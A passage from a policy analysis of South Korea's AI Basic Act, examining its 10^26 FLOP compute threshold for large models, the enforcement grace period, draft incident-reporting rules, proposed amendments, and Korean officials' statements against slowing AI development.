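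The release doesn't estimate how dangerous a model becomes at 10^26 FLOP. The ministry cited two foreign numbers and adopted the higher one, which is easier on developers. This fits the rest of the release, where the ministry describes its approach as promotion first, with only the minimum necessary regulation. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, presented the decree as a foundation for Korea's place among the world's top three AI powers.

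Because the ministry followed foreign examples, the law is weaker evidence of Korea's openness to chip limits than it would be if Seoul had worked out the computing threshold for itself. It suggests that Korea might take notice if the United States and Europe limited AI chips first, though such limits would reduce Korean exporters' sales.

### What a developer has to do

Once a model qualifies, the company responsible must identify, assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life. The company must also set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the ministry. The Act leaves the details to a ministerial notice, and BSA commented on a draft of that notice in August 2026.

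The draft would require a company to report an incident within 24 hours of learning about it. The company would then have seven days from that report to describe its first response, and 15 days to explain the cause, the damage, what it had done about the remaining risk and how it would prevent a repeat. BSA objects that the EU and California generally allow 15 days for a report on a serious incident, with shorter deadlines for the gravest cases. BSA has an interest in looser deadlines because its members include OpenAI and Microsoft, which might have to meet the ones in the draft. Still, the comparison shows that the ministry isn't always copying the mildest foreign rule.

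Under the draft, training compute also includes all operations connected with training, such as data preparation and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model for a narrower purpose). A company may leave out operations that did not materially improve the model's performance. A company that brings a model under Article 32 by substantially modifying it takes on all the duties.

Suppose an American developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and a Korean company trains it further with another 1.5 × 10^25. The total is 1.05 × 10^26, just over the threshold. If the model also meets the conditions on technology and risk, the Korean company would have to assess risks from all of the training, while the American developer would have no duties under Article 32. BSA complains that this puts the burden on the party that knows least about how the original model was developed. It wants the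 ministry to define "substantial" modification and to limit such a company's duties to the risks its own changes create.

This accounting is the part of the law most closely tied to hardware, because it depends on a developer's records of its chips. Under Article 40, the ministry can inspect a company's premises and demand data if it suspects a breach or receives a complaint, a power that the AI Safety Institute appears to lack. In time, Korean officials could become good at checking the size of training runs, and an international ceiling on training would need people who can do that.

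This is probably the best argument that Article 32 makes stronger measures easier to adopt. But the argument is limited, because Article 40 provides for investigations of suspected breaches, not routine monitoring of computing clusters, and auditing training runs is little preparation for inspecting memory plants.

### Foreign companies and a small fine

Article 4 extends the Act to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. It exempts AI that serves only national defence or security, so a military model could be trained with more than 10^26 FLOP without coming under Article 32.

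Some foreign companies with no address or office in Korea must appoint a domestic representative, who submits their safety results to the ministry. A company needs one if, in the previous year, it had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $660 million), AI service revenue of at least 10 billion won, or an average of at least a million daily Korean users over the last three months. It also needs one if the ministry has fined it for ignoring an order. In *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*, the Asia Business Daily expected the rule to apply to those two companies.

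According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the ministry investigates suspected breaches of Article 32 and orders the company to stop or correct any breach it finds. The company can be fined only if it ignores the order, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The government plans to spend 390 million won on each Vera Rubin accelerator, about 13 times the maximum fine.

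For a large developer, the order could matter more than the fine. Few companies want to defy a government in public, and a company that had to suspend a service in Korea could lose customers there. But the order would address the breach, such as a missing risk assessment. Once the company had carried out the assessment, Article 32 would not require it to ask permission before training a larger model.

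### How far Korean developers are from the threshold

The Korean government supplies accelerators to companies building foundation models, large general-purpose models that others can adapt. On 16 July 2026 Bae told President Lee that each company in the programme was receiving 753 of Nvidia's B200 accelerators. He said about 10,000 would let Korea match Mythos, Anthropic's most advanced model (서, 2026, *李대통령 "미토스 접근 막힌다고 보고 대비해야"⋯배경훈 "GPU 지원 있으면 미토스급 모델 개발"*).

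These numbers make it possible to estimate when a Korean team would reach the threshold. Assume that a B200 can perform about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and that a team achieves 40% of that speed in practice. Its 753 accelerators would then deliver

753 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.40 ≈ 6.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

Dividing the threshold by this speed gives the training time:

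10^26 / (6.8 × 10^17) ≈ 1.5 × 10^8 seconds, or about 4.7 years.

The same calculation for the larger cluster, and for the EU's threshold, gives these results:

| B200 accelerators | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP (EU) | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP (Korea) |
|---|---|---|
| 753 | 171 days | 4.7 years |
| 10,000 | 13 days | 129 days |

The training time depends on how efficiently the team uses its chips. At 30% of rated speed, the 753 accelerators would need 6.2 years to reach 10^26 operations and the 10,000 would need 171 days. At 50%, the times fall to 3.7 years and 103 days. Eight-bit arithmetic could at best roughly halve these times, and a company can add its own accelerators to the state's. Even so, a team with 753 B200s is very unlikely to reach the Korean threshold, because training would take so long that the model would be out of date before it was finished.

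The same team could pass the EU's threshold in less than six months. A Korean threshold of 10^25 could therefore have brought state-backed developers under Article 32 almost immediately, whereas they remain well below the actual threshold of 10^26. The ministry has not given this as a reason for its choice, and its wish to match the American figure is enough to explain it. But the higher threshold did make the law easier for Korean companies to accept.

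Other state projects are even further from reaching 10^26 FLOP. Shin & Kim's *국가 인공지능 혁신의 마중물, 국가 인공지능 사업 52개 과제 선정* (2026) reports that the government allotted 2,832 of the 10,000 advanced GPUs it had secured to 52 projects across its ministries, an average of about 54 each. If all of them were B200s, a project with 54 would need about 65 years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

The duties will therefore probably apply first to foreign companies with very large models and many Korean users. If the ministry is right that no model yet meets all the conditions, the duties apply to no one now. Korean developers could become subject to them later. Training on the 10,000 accelerators that Bae asked for would take a Korean model past 10^26 FLOP in a little over four months, and the newer Vera Rubin chips in the government's plans should do it faster.

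The government would then be paying for the computing that brings a Korean company under Korea's safety law. It could raise the threshold by decree to spare that company. Keeping the threshold and enforcing Article 32 against a model it had paid for would be much better evidence that the government is willing to restrain Korean industry than passing a law that burdens foreign companies first.

### Hardware and data centres in the Act

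The Act sets no ceiling on training compute and requires no licence for a training run. It doesn't provide for counting chips or limit the number or size of data centres. None of the 46 article titles listed by the Ministry of Science and ICT covers these subjects, and the law firms' accounts of the Act's duties don't include them either. DLA Piper adds that the Act, unlike the EU's, has no list of prohibited AI practices.

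The *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, as translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines "AI technology" as the hardware, software or application technologies needed to implement AI. Someone looking for a legal basis for limits on chips might start with this definition, because the Assembly has already accepted hardware as part of the law's subject.

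But the definition itself imposes no duties. The term matters most in the articles on promotion, under which the government supports the development of AI technology, sets standards and helps companies adopt it. The safety duties fall on AI business operators, those who develop and provide AI or offer products and services that use it. Selling memory to Nvidia doesn't make SK Hynix an operator, and Samsung would be one because of its AI models, not its memory plants.

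The definition could affect Article 32 slightly. The decree's condition that a model use "state-of-the-art AI technology" contains the same term, so the ministry could perhaps consider which chips a developer used when it decides whether a model qualifies. Using old chips might then help a developer avoid the duties, but it would still be legal to make, buy and use new ones.

The Act encourages the building of more data centres. Article 25 directs the government to pursue policies for building and running AI data centres, and allows it to give administrative and financial support. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the aim as infrastructure that companies of all sizes can use to train and develop models. Article 23 provides for AI clusters, districts where the state brings AI companies together and supports them. The September 2025 draft of the decree also listed computing infrastructure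 among the support the state could provide to companies adopting AI.

The chapter on developing AI technology and industry now has 17 articles, and the chapter on ethics and trust has ten, including Article 32. A count of articles is a rough measure, since one strict duty can outweigh several offers of support. Article 32 requires a company that trains a very large model to manage its risks and report to the ministry. Article 25 allows public funding for companies that build data centres, which adds to demand for the products that an output limit would restrict.

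## How the ministry has applied the compute threshold since January 2026

On 20 January 2026, two days before the AI Basic Act took effect, the Ministry of Science and ICT told reporters in Seoul that its rule on very large models did not yet apply to anyone. Kim Kyung-man, the head of the ministry's AI policy office, said no AI in Korea or abroad met the criteria for high-performance AI. ZDNet Korea reports that he presented the safety duties as a precaution against much more powerful future systems. The ministry also promised to delay investigations and fines under the Act for at least a year.

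### Grok 4 and the empty class

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimates that Elon Musk's xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. That is five times the Korean threshold. Such estimates are uncertain because developers rarely publish their totals, but Grok 4 would fall below the threshold only if this estimate were more than five times too high.

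A rough calculation suggests that the figure is within reach of a large developer. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% of that speed, 100,000 of them deliver

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

Such a cluster passes 10^26 FLOP after about 29 days and 5 × 10^26 after about 145.

If Epoch's estimate is even roughly right, compute can't be the reason no model qualified. The ministry must have doubted the estimate or relied on the decree's other two conditions, that a model use state-of-the-art technology and that it could have a broad and serious effect on people. Kim said only that the ministry would consider compute, technical level and other conditions together. Press accounts of the briefing don't specify which condition ruled out the largest models.

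The condition on technology is unlikely to be the reason, since Grok 4 was only six months old and had been among the strongest models at its release. The condition on risk is more open to interpretation. Kyunghyang Shinmun describes the safety duty as a response to the possibility that highly advanced AI might escape control and seriously damage society. An official thinking of that danger could reasonably leave out a chatbot, however much computing went into it. But the decree also covers effects on basic rights, so Grok plausibly met the condition if it is read literally. Lee notes in her paper for the Stimson Center that, in the month of the briefing, people could use Grok to turn ordinary photographs into sexually explicit ones.

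The further conditions therefore probably explain the gap, but only because the ministry reads them narrowly. In October 2025 CCIA, a trade association for large technology companies, urged the ministry to move these three conditions from its guidelines into the decree for legal certainty, and the final decree contains them.

The ministry does not appear to have named any model as meeting the compute threshold since January. BSA, the software association, discussed the duties at length in August without mentioning a named model, although its member OpenAI would have reason to care. This is weak evidence, since a company and the ministry could settle the question in private.

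It has become harder for the ministry to exclude models on the ground that they don't meet the risk condition. In June the ministry confirmed that a state security agency had access to Anthropic's Mythos, and it made an agreement with Anthropic that covers information on cyber threats. It would be awkward for the ministry to treat a model as a matter of national security and also find that it has no broad effect on people's safety. But to apply Article 32, the ministry would still need to know how much compute went into the model, and it has suspended the investigations through which it could demand that information.

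### The grace period

Companies were offered more relief as the law's start date approached. In September 2025 the ministry planned a grace period for fines but had not decided its length, according to *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines Under the Framework Act* (2025), a note from the Seoul law firm Bae, Kim & Lee. The November draft of the decree set the grace period at a year or more, as Lee reports. At the January briefing, the ministry extended the grace period to fact-finding investigations as well.

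The suspension of investigations matters more than the suspension of fines, because the ministry can fine a company only for ignoring an order, and an order normally follows an investigation. The duties remain law, and ZDNet Korea reports that the ministry suspended enforcement "in principle", which leaves room for exceptions. But a company that ignored Article 32 in 2026 would have faced little risk of an investigation or a fine.

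CCIA had asked for a moratorium of at least six months and preferably a year, and the ministry granted a year. One legislator wanted to go further and delay the law until January 2029. The Korea Herald reports that officials may extend the grace period depending on international standards and market conditions. Korea could therefore put off enforcing its rules if other governments weaken theirs.

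Civil society groups object that the law was weak even before the ministry suspended enforcement. Kim Ha-na, who chairs the digital information committee of Minbyun, an association of progressive lawyers, told Kyunghyang Shinmun that the Act does not guarantee the rights of people affected by AI. She also wants it to prohibit some uses, as the European Union bans systems that manipulate people subconsciously. The national human rights commission warned that the decree was vague and would leave gaps. Lee would rather phase in enforcement than extend the grace period, and would raise the fines. The Korean maximum is about $20,000, while the EU's AI Act allows fines of 35 million euros, roughly 2,000 times as much.

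The ministry responded that it never intended a strict law. "The goal is not to stop AI development through regulation," Kim Kyung-man said at the briefing, and he called the Act a foundation for further discussion. He said over 80% of its provisions promote industry. The ministry set up a support desk for companies and promised a study group with members from industry, universities and civil society to look for improvements. It pointed to existing criminal and communications law as the way to deal with people who make and spread illegal deepfakes.

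The ministry has also narrowly interpreted "high-impact AI", the Act's other class with demanding duties. Kim said that AI counts as high-impact only if it does dangerous work in a listed field without human intervention. The ministry's possible example was self-driving systems at level 4 or above, which can drive without a person ready to take over. A program that recommends job applicants is outside the class if a person makes the final decision. But one duty on high-impact AI is to keep a human in charge, so a company might avoid the class by meeting that duty. By September, companies had made only about ten requests for an official ruling on whether their systems were high-impact, according to 이, and the ministry was revising its guidelines, aiming to issue them in January 2027.

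Korean companies' questions are mostly about the law's rules on transparency and high-impact AI. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reports 461 online queries to the support desk by late September. Of these, 212 concerned transparency, such as how to label AI output, and 117 high-impact AI. That leaves 132 for all other subjects, including large models.

Start-ups have complained the loudest about the Act. *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law* (Mok, 2026) reports that 98% of the 101 Korean AI start-ups surveyed by the Startup Alliance had no system for complying with it. But no ordinary start-up can afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The threshold has not affected Korean companies, so domestic opposition to the Act is weak evidence of how they would react to a limit on computing.

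### The draft notice of August 2026

Article 32 leaves the methods for carrying out the safety duties to a ministerial notice. The ministry published a first draft in September 2025, and in August 2026, seven months after the law took effect, companies were still commenting on a draft. The delay did little practical harm if no model qualified, but a company with a qualifying model would have had no binding instructions to follow.

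The text's definition of "risk" became stricter. The first draft, as Bae, Kim & Lee summarise it, covered only technically foreseeable dangers to rights or public safety. The version that BSA quotes defines risk as the likelihood and severity of harm to life, physical safety or basic rights at any point in the system's life, and the definition doesn't require the harm to be foreseeable. A company would have to report an incident when a malfunction or similar failure causes such harm or seriously endangers the public.

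BSA objects to this definition mainly because the Korean constitution recognises many basic rights, including equality, privacy, free expression, property and choice of occupation. If a chatbot invented a criminal record for a job applicant, who then lost an offer, that could count as a violation of basic rights, and the developer would have 24 hours to report it. BSA fears that companies would flood the ministry with minor reports, or would examine fewer risks to have fewer to report. The first fear seems well founded. The second is also plausible, though a company that deliberately looked for fewer risks would breach the duty to identify them. BSA wants to limit reporting to death, serious injury and substantial loss of property.

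The draft also doesn't make clear when the 24 hours begin. A developer may suspect an incident on Monday, have good reason to believe it happened by Wednesday and confirm it on Friday. BSA wants the 24 hours to start only on confirmation. The draft also leaves unclear whether the duties apply to a model or to each system built on it. One language model can be part of hundreds of products, and CCIA had asked the ministry ten months earlier to apply the threshold to models because a developer might otherwise have to repeat the same assessment for every product.

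The Act may also fail to cover models that a company uses only internally. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports a warning from Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, about a bank that builds its own AI to assess loans. The Act defines a developer as someone who develops and provides AI, so the bank could argue that it isn't an AI business because it provides customers with loans and uses the AI only internally. Kang wants the law to rule out this reading. A company that trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and used it only for its own research could make the same argument. If the argument succeeded, a rule meant to prepare for dangerous future systems wouldn't cover the model until the company sold access to it.

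BSA asked the ministry to postpone the notice until the study group, which began work in March 2026, had finished its review. BSA is a member of the group and expects it to consider whether cumulative compute is still the right criterion. If the ministry issued the notice first, companies might build reporting systems for rules that it then replaced. But a study group can take a long time, and waiting for it would leave Article 32 without binding detail well into 2027. It is unclear whether the ministry has since issued the notice or postponed it.

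The ministry kept working on the notice, which showed that it wanted the rule to be usable some day. It drafted short deadlines and counted fine-tuning towards the threshold, although CCIA had asked it to exclude fine-tuned models. It would have had little reason to enter that dispute if it regarded Article 32 as merely symbolic. But strict terms are also easier to write when they don't yet apply to any model.

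### Amendments and the proposal to designate models

The National Assembly amended the Act before it came into force. *South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved* (Yoo, 2025) describes the changes as a reorganisation of the presidential AI committee, preparations for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) and more support for innovation, public-sector use and vulnerable groups. Some changes took effect with the Act in January, and the rest followed on 21 July.

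The July provisions mostly promote the use of AI, and none of the changes described in Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a briefing on the draft decree, affects the compute threshold. According to the briefing, public bodies must give priority consideration to AI products when they buy goods and services. The state can pay for AI services for people who struggle to use or afford them, a group that the draft extended to job seekers, farmers and employees of small firms outside the capital region. Other provisions help start-ups raise money and let universities and companies set up AI research institutes with state support.

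Legislators then proposed further changes to the Act in nine bills between 22 June and 3 August, according to 안 (2026) in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One would make companies set limits in advance on what AI agents may do. Another would require security reviews before public bodies use AI, and a third would relax labelling for minor edits to images. On 3 August, Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party and nine colleagues proposed the most important bill for large models, which would let the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety.

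The sponsors argue that powerful new models have made such threats real, and that the current law has only general provisions on high-impact AI and no adequate system for managing high-risk models. Article 32, which had taken effect just over six months earlier, was supposed to be that system, so their argument suggests it had done little.

Designation could cover dangerous models that a compute test would miss. Suppose one developer uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train an unremarkable model, while another uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train one that is exceptionally good at breaking into computer networks. A pure compute test would cover only the first model, but an official with the power to designate models could choose to regulate only the second. CCIA cites the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 as a real example of the problem because, in its view, the model is comparable to some that Korea would regulate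 but took far less computing to train.

ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy*, a report from a Washington think tank, similarly argues against the threshold. It calls compute a blunt trigger and an unreliable guide to risk, and recommends that the Assembly remove the threshold from Article 32. Under its proposal, the AI Safety Institute would instead test models already in use, monitor failures and publish its findings. This would focus attention on what systems do, but only after their release. With its six technical evaluators, the institute could examine only a small share of the models on the Korean market.

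A compute test has the advantage that a developer can apply it before training starts. Designation requires the state to know that a model exists and have evidence of what it can do, but the Korean institute has had no regular access to models before launch. Designation also gives officials more freedom to spare a Korean company or single out a foreign one. The present law already has some of this weakness, because its conditions on technology and risk depend on the ministry's judgement.

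Kim Sung-won's bill could make Korea stricter about dangerous models while moving it further from limits on hardware. Officials who apply a compute threshold gain experience they could later use to enforce a ceiling on training, whereas a government that designates models by their behaviour doesn't need to count chips. So even if the bill passed, it would be weak evidence that Korea was moving towards limits on accelerators.

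The bill's progress since August is unclear. Its introduction means little by itself, because any ten members of the National Assembly can introduce a bill, and Kim's had exactly ten sponsors. Members and the government introduced 477 bills mentioning AI between the start of the current term in 2024 and 19 October 2026, compared with 170 in the entire previous four-year term.

### The legislative framework of November 2026

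The National AI Strategy Committee, the presidential body that coordinates AI policy, responded to the large number of bills with common rules for ministries. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) reports that the committee adopted them at its third plenary meeting, on 6 November. Under these rules, if the AI Basic Act or another existing law can deal with a problem, ministries should amend that law or its decrees before proposing a separate one. For companies, ministries should prefer clarifying existing standards to adding new duties.

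There are exceptions. Defence and national security may get their own law because the Act doesn't cover them. Fields such as AI data centres, where the committee thinks quick legislation would help Korean industry compete, may also get their own. And the government intends to legislate quickly if the misuse of AI poses a real threat to life, physical safety or basic rights and current law can't handle it.

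Kim Sung-won's proposal amends the existing Act, as the committee prefers, but it would probably conflict with the framework by putting new duties on companies. The government could support it under the exception for threats to life and rights, or reject it by arguing that Article 32 already covers large models and needs only clearer terms. The framework guides ministries but doesn't bind the Assembly.

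The exception for data centres is the most revealing part for hardware, because they are the only kind of computing infrastructure that the committee singled out for possible separate legislation, and it wants more of them. A cap on memory or accelerator production would be a new burden on companies, which ministries are meant to avoid under the framework. The committee also created a task force on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, to identify ten additions to the national AI action plan by June 2027. The task force would be a natural place to start discussing stronger limits if the Korean government began to consider them, but its brief is to prepare the country for superintelligence and does not include preventing it.

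Legal specialists are also cautious. At a seminar on 16 November, Jung Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service called for clearer rules on who is liable when AI agents cause harm, and for the government to assess the social and economic effects of any new regulation before legislating.

### What the threshold has cost Korea

Article 32 has probably cost Korean companies nothing so far beyond some legal advice. The ministry says the article has applied to no one, and it suspended enforcement before it began. The duties would not be heavy even if they did apply. CCIA, a trade association whose members would be among the first to bear them, opposes the rule but called the duties "not onerous" and in line with what companies already do voluntarily.

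The ministry kept the compute test despite the risk of a trade dispute with the United States. CCIA warned that the threshold would fall mainly on American developers and leave out Korean and Chinese ones, which could breach Korea's obligations under World Trade Organization rules and its free trade agreement with the United States. Mok, writing in February 2026 while the two countries were negotiating over tariffs, expected the American government to dislike the law. Keeping the test is the best evidence in this episode that the Korean government will accept some friction for the sake of a safety rule. The evidence is weaker because the ministry also granted the grace period and said that no American model qualified, both of which made a dispute less likely.

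Passing the law also brought rewards that had nothing to do with a willingness to limit AI. According to The Korea Herald, officials called its safety duties for frontier AI a world first in legislation, though the EU's rules for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025. Mok suggests that the Seoul summit made Korean politicians enthusiastic about AI safety and that they wanted to be at the forefront. That can't be the whole explanation, because the first general AI bill dates from 2021, before the summit, but it is a reason to treat the summit and the law as partly the same signal.

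Almost any government can easily pass a rule that binds nobody, including one that would never restrict its chip makers. In the earlier invented example, a government closed to output limits had a 70% chance of adopting a compute threshold, and the law raised the observer's estimate of Korea's openness from 10% to 12.5%. If the observer raises that chance to 85% because of the empty class and the grace period, the estimate rises only to 10.5%.

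The ministry could still make the rule better evidence of Korea's openness to limits on AI chips by investigating a developer whose model appears to exceed 10^26 FLOP. It could do this from 22 January 2027, when the first year of the grace period ends. The first such developer would probably be American, so the investigation would expose Korea to the trade dispute it has so far avoided. SK Hynix and Samsung would continue selling memory to that developer's chip suppliers during the investigation.

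## What Korean leaders and experts say about slowing AI development

Between July and October 2026, South Korea's president, its science minister and the vice chairman of its AI strategy council each said publicly how fast the country should develop AI. These statements are more direct evidence of what the government wants than the AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed for many reasons. But the officials were mostly speaking to Korean audiences about Korea's own pace, and a government that refuses to slow down alone may still be willing to slow down with others.

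### Mythos and the case for a Korean model

In April 2026, Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model that can find weaknesses in software and plan a break-in about as well as a human expert. In June, soon after a Korean security agency gained access to Mythos, the US government put an export control on the Mythos 5 model. It had partly lifted the control by mid-July.

President Lee brought up the episode on 16 July, when the science ministry and other agencies reported to him. 서 reports that Lee compared Korea to a household that relies on someone else to guard its front gate, and said the guard might take offence, throw the gate open and leave. So he told the ministries to prepare as if Korea were going to lose access to Mythos. When science minister Bae Kyung-hoon asked for about 10,000 GPUs to build a comparable model, Lee replied that the government should buy them as quickly as possible.

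At the same meeting, Lee said that a difference of half a step decides whether a country leads or chases, and that even a small lead gives it choices, according to 세계일보's *업무보고 2일차 맞은 李 "과학기술 무시한 나라가 흥한 예 없어"*. He takes a similar view of much more powerful AI. On 9 April, he and his aides had defined superintelligence as a core strategic asset for the nation, to help solve humanity's hardest problems, Newspim reports.

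Ha Jung-woo drew the same lesson from Mythos on 31 August, when he became standing vice chairman of the National AI Strategy Committee, which Lee heads. Ha used to run an AI research centre at Naver's cloud company and was Lee's first AI secretary until April, when he left for an unsuccessful run for parliament. He warned that controls on the best models could return at any time (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). He said unequal access to such models could lead to gaps in national capabilities, so Korea must keep its own ability to build them. He also wanted to remove obstacles to approving data centres.

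Lee and Ha took Mythos as a reason to build a Korean model rather than to seek international limits on dangerous ones. The government's first step does respond to the danger, since it is a model trained on security data to help defend Korean systems. But Lee and Ha treated dependence on a foreign supplier as the more urgent problem, and a limit on chips would not solve it.

### Ha's bargaining card

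In an interview on 26 March, while he was still Lee's AI secretary, Ha also called Samsung and SK Hynix a strong bargaining card, according to OhmyNews. He said the heads of Nvidia and AMD were coming to Korea because they needed HBM.

He developed the idea on 18 July, while out of office, at a business forum on the island of Jeju. He argued that Korea needs electricity, GPUs, data centres and basic technology to be sovereign in AI, and that memory chips are its main leverage for getting what it lacks. The Seoul daily 서울신문 also quotes his prediction that states will come to manage AI like nuclear weapons, by which he meant that they would restrict exports of powerful models. He concluded that Korea should export "intelligence", meaning AI services run in its own data centres. 안 (2026), in *하정우 "2030년까지 AI 골든타임…정책 연속성·실행력 중요"*, reports that he repeated that aim in office on 8 September and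 said the period until at least 2030 would be decisive.

Ha's remarks leave room for a bargain over memory, but he mostly wants more computing power in exchange, and a worldwide limit on accelerators would make that scarcer. Korea's leverage also depends on its government and companies deciding who gets the memory. They would lose much of that control if an international body set the quantity and allocated it.

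### Bae's answer to the proposal for a slower pace

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that companies develop frontier models more slowly so safety measures could catch up. Yonhap describes his three steps: outside evaluators working permanently inside AI companies, common safety standards among democracies, and eventually worldwide cooperation. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the general idea.

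Bae answered four days later on social media that "we cannot afford to slow down the pace of AI development," as quoted in The Korea Times' *Korea cannot afford to slow down AI development* (2026). He argued that a country already ahead can adjust its pace, but one still catching up has to create new markets at the same time. The gap between countries with and without frontier models could spread from technology to industry, national security and future growth.

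Bae called for "speed responsibility" instead of "speed control". 안 reports that he wanted Korea to press the accelerator in research and industry while fitting brakes that work. He accepted that the critics had raised serious problems, including unpredictable risks from AI in sensitive fields, and said safety technology and rules had to advance faster too. He also promised to prepare a new project to build a frontier model. 서울신문 (2026) connects the debate to the ministry's revision of its guidelines on high-impact AI. According to the newspaper, the government thinks clearer duties in the riskiest fields would help the AI industry develop faster.

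Bae's post is clear evidence that Korea won't slow down by itself. It is much weaker evidence that Korea would reject an agreement that also binds the United States and China, because a minister who would welcome one could still refuse to go first. Suppose we start from the earlier invented figure of a 10% chance that Seoul is open to an output limit, and that an open government had an 80% chance of making such a statement and a closed one 95%. The post would then lower the estimate only to about 8.6%.

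The fall should perhaps be a little larger. Amodei had explicitly proposed international cooperation, so Bae could easily have said that Korea would slow down if others did, but the press reports of his post mention no such condition.

Bae's argument also gives him more reason to oppose a limit on chips than one on training compute, even without considering the memory makers' sales. If governments froze the world's stock of AI chips, American companies would keep clusters of 100,000 or more accelerators while a Korean team kept its several hundred. A limit on chip production that left existing chips in place would have a similar but milder effect, unless countries that were behind received a larger share of the new chips. A fixed ceiling on training compute would let Korea catch up until it reached the ceiling.

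### The October seminar and the superintelligence task force

The strategy committee discussed the question on 1 October at a seminar for about 70 people from ministries, state agencies and research institutes. According to 김, it adopted Bae's phrase "speed responsibility" as the direction for Korea. 박 (2026) reports in *국가AI전략위 “AI 속도조절 없다”* that Ha conceded AI had become more dangerous, but said it was important to find a way for Korea to become a leading country.

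Kim Sung-hoon, the chief executive of Upstage, a Korean company that develops language models, warned that slowing down at home would make the gap with the large foreign companies permanent. 서 reports that he wanted Korea first to acquire AI that can improve itself, and then to consider pacing its development in line with global trends. That is conditional support for a slower pace, but meeting the condition would defeat the purpose for many people who want a slowdown, since self-improving AI is among the things they most want to prevent.

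Choi Dae-seon, who heads an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, argued that Korea's existing rules were inadequate because neither the high-impact class nor a test based on compute could deal with general-purpose models whose abilities are hard to predict. Lee Han-wool of the security company AIM Intelligence called for Korea to evaluate and control models independently while working with other countries. Kim Myung-joo, the director of the AI Safety Institute, also took part in the discussion. The committee heard calls for stronger safeguards but still decided against a slower pace.

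Ha directly oversees the superintelligence task force that the committee set up in November, as well as six other task forces. The committee planned to settle the members and targets that month and start work at the end of it, with the ten proposed tasks due by June 2027. Ha also oversees a task force on strategic cooperation with other countries, where a proposal for international limits might fit at least as well.

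Lee described superintelligence in April as a strategic asset, and another of the new groups is to test at least ten combinations of Korean models and Korean-designed AI chips. Both suggest that Seoul has not begun to treat superintelligence mainly as a danger, though the task force's name could suggest that it has. The ten tasks could still include preparations for an international agreement. That would be better evidence of openness to limits than the creation of the task force, because it would mean that officials had considered limits and chosen to pursue them.

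### Support for international controls if the danger grows

Outside the government, several prominent Koreans reject a slower pace for now but can imagine stronger controls. Lee Kwang-hyung, a former president of KAIST, Korea's leading science and technology university, told Seoul Shinmun in October that the call to slow AI development reflected both real concern and the leading companies' wish to protect their position. He said slowing down isn't an option for Korea while the United States and China compete so fiercely.

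But Lee Kwang-hyung also expected countries to create an international regulator like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) if AI came to threaten humanity's survival as nuclear weapons do. Ha had also compared AI with nuclear weapons, in July, but concluded that Korea needed its own AI. The IAEA inspects nuclear material and facilities, so an equivalent for AI might well inspect chips and data centres, although Lee didn't go into such detail. He also inferred from the intensity of the current race that AI was not yet a real threat. This inference is weak, since countries also raced to build nuclear weapons.

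Kim Jin-hyung, an emeritus professor at KAIST, told Yonhap that Korea could hardly stop developing AI just because the large American companies had stopped, but that it might attract international criticism if it carried on alone. He recommended building practical AI for companies and national problems rather than racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Yonhap adds that Washington has tied its chip export controls to its security alliances and might ask allies to act jointly on AI safety too. Korea could then end up accepting limits that its own officials had not sought.

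Ha Min-hoe, a management consultant, accepted Bae's refusal to slow down but wanted more safety measures than Bae had offered. In a column for Newspim on 20 October, Ha proposed extending the incident-reporting duty for very large models to cover AI agents, and letting companies report near misses without fear of punishment, as airlines do. Ha also proposed that public bodies buy only agents that had passed safety tests. These measures would make Korea stricter about AI products without limiting the number of chips.

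### What 96 Korean experts thought in 2024

*AGI 안전 및 거버넌스 관행(practice)에 관한 국내외 전문가 인식 비교* (정, 2024) is a survey from ETRI, the state research institute that houses the AI Safety Institute. 정 asked 96 Korean experts about 50 safety practices and compared their answers with those from a foreign survey. Each item stated that AGI developers should follow a given practice, and 정 scored the answers from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). The analysis is 정's own, not ETRI's official view.

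| AGI developers should ... | Korean average | Foreign average |
|---|---|---|
| evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities | 1.66 | 1.88 |
| stop development when they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 0.98 | 1.61 |
| have outsiders audit powerful models before release | 0.91 | 1.80 |
| register training runs above a certain size with the authorities | 0.29 | 1.06 |
| increase the compute and data for their largest models only gradually | −0.17 | 1.16 |
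| not release models far more capable than existing ones | −0.69 | 0.64 |

The Korean experts supported testing almost as strongly as the foreign ones did, and on average they somewhat agreed that a developer should stop if a model proved dangerous. They were much less supportive of rules that would slow development before anyone had found a danger. Gradual scaling and a ban on large jumps in capability were the only two of the 50 practices with a negative Korean average. Registering large training runs, the item closest to the compute threshold that the Assembly passed that December, ranked fifth from last.

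Small differences in the table mean little. If the answers had a standard deviation of about 1.2, a typical spread for such a scale, the margin of error for 96 people would be

1.96 × 1.2 / √96 ≈ 0.24.

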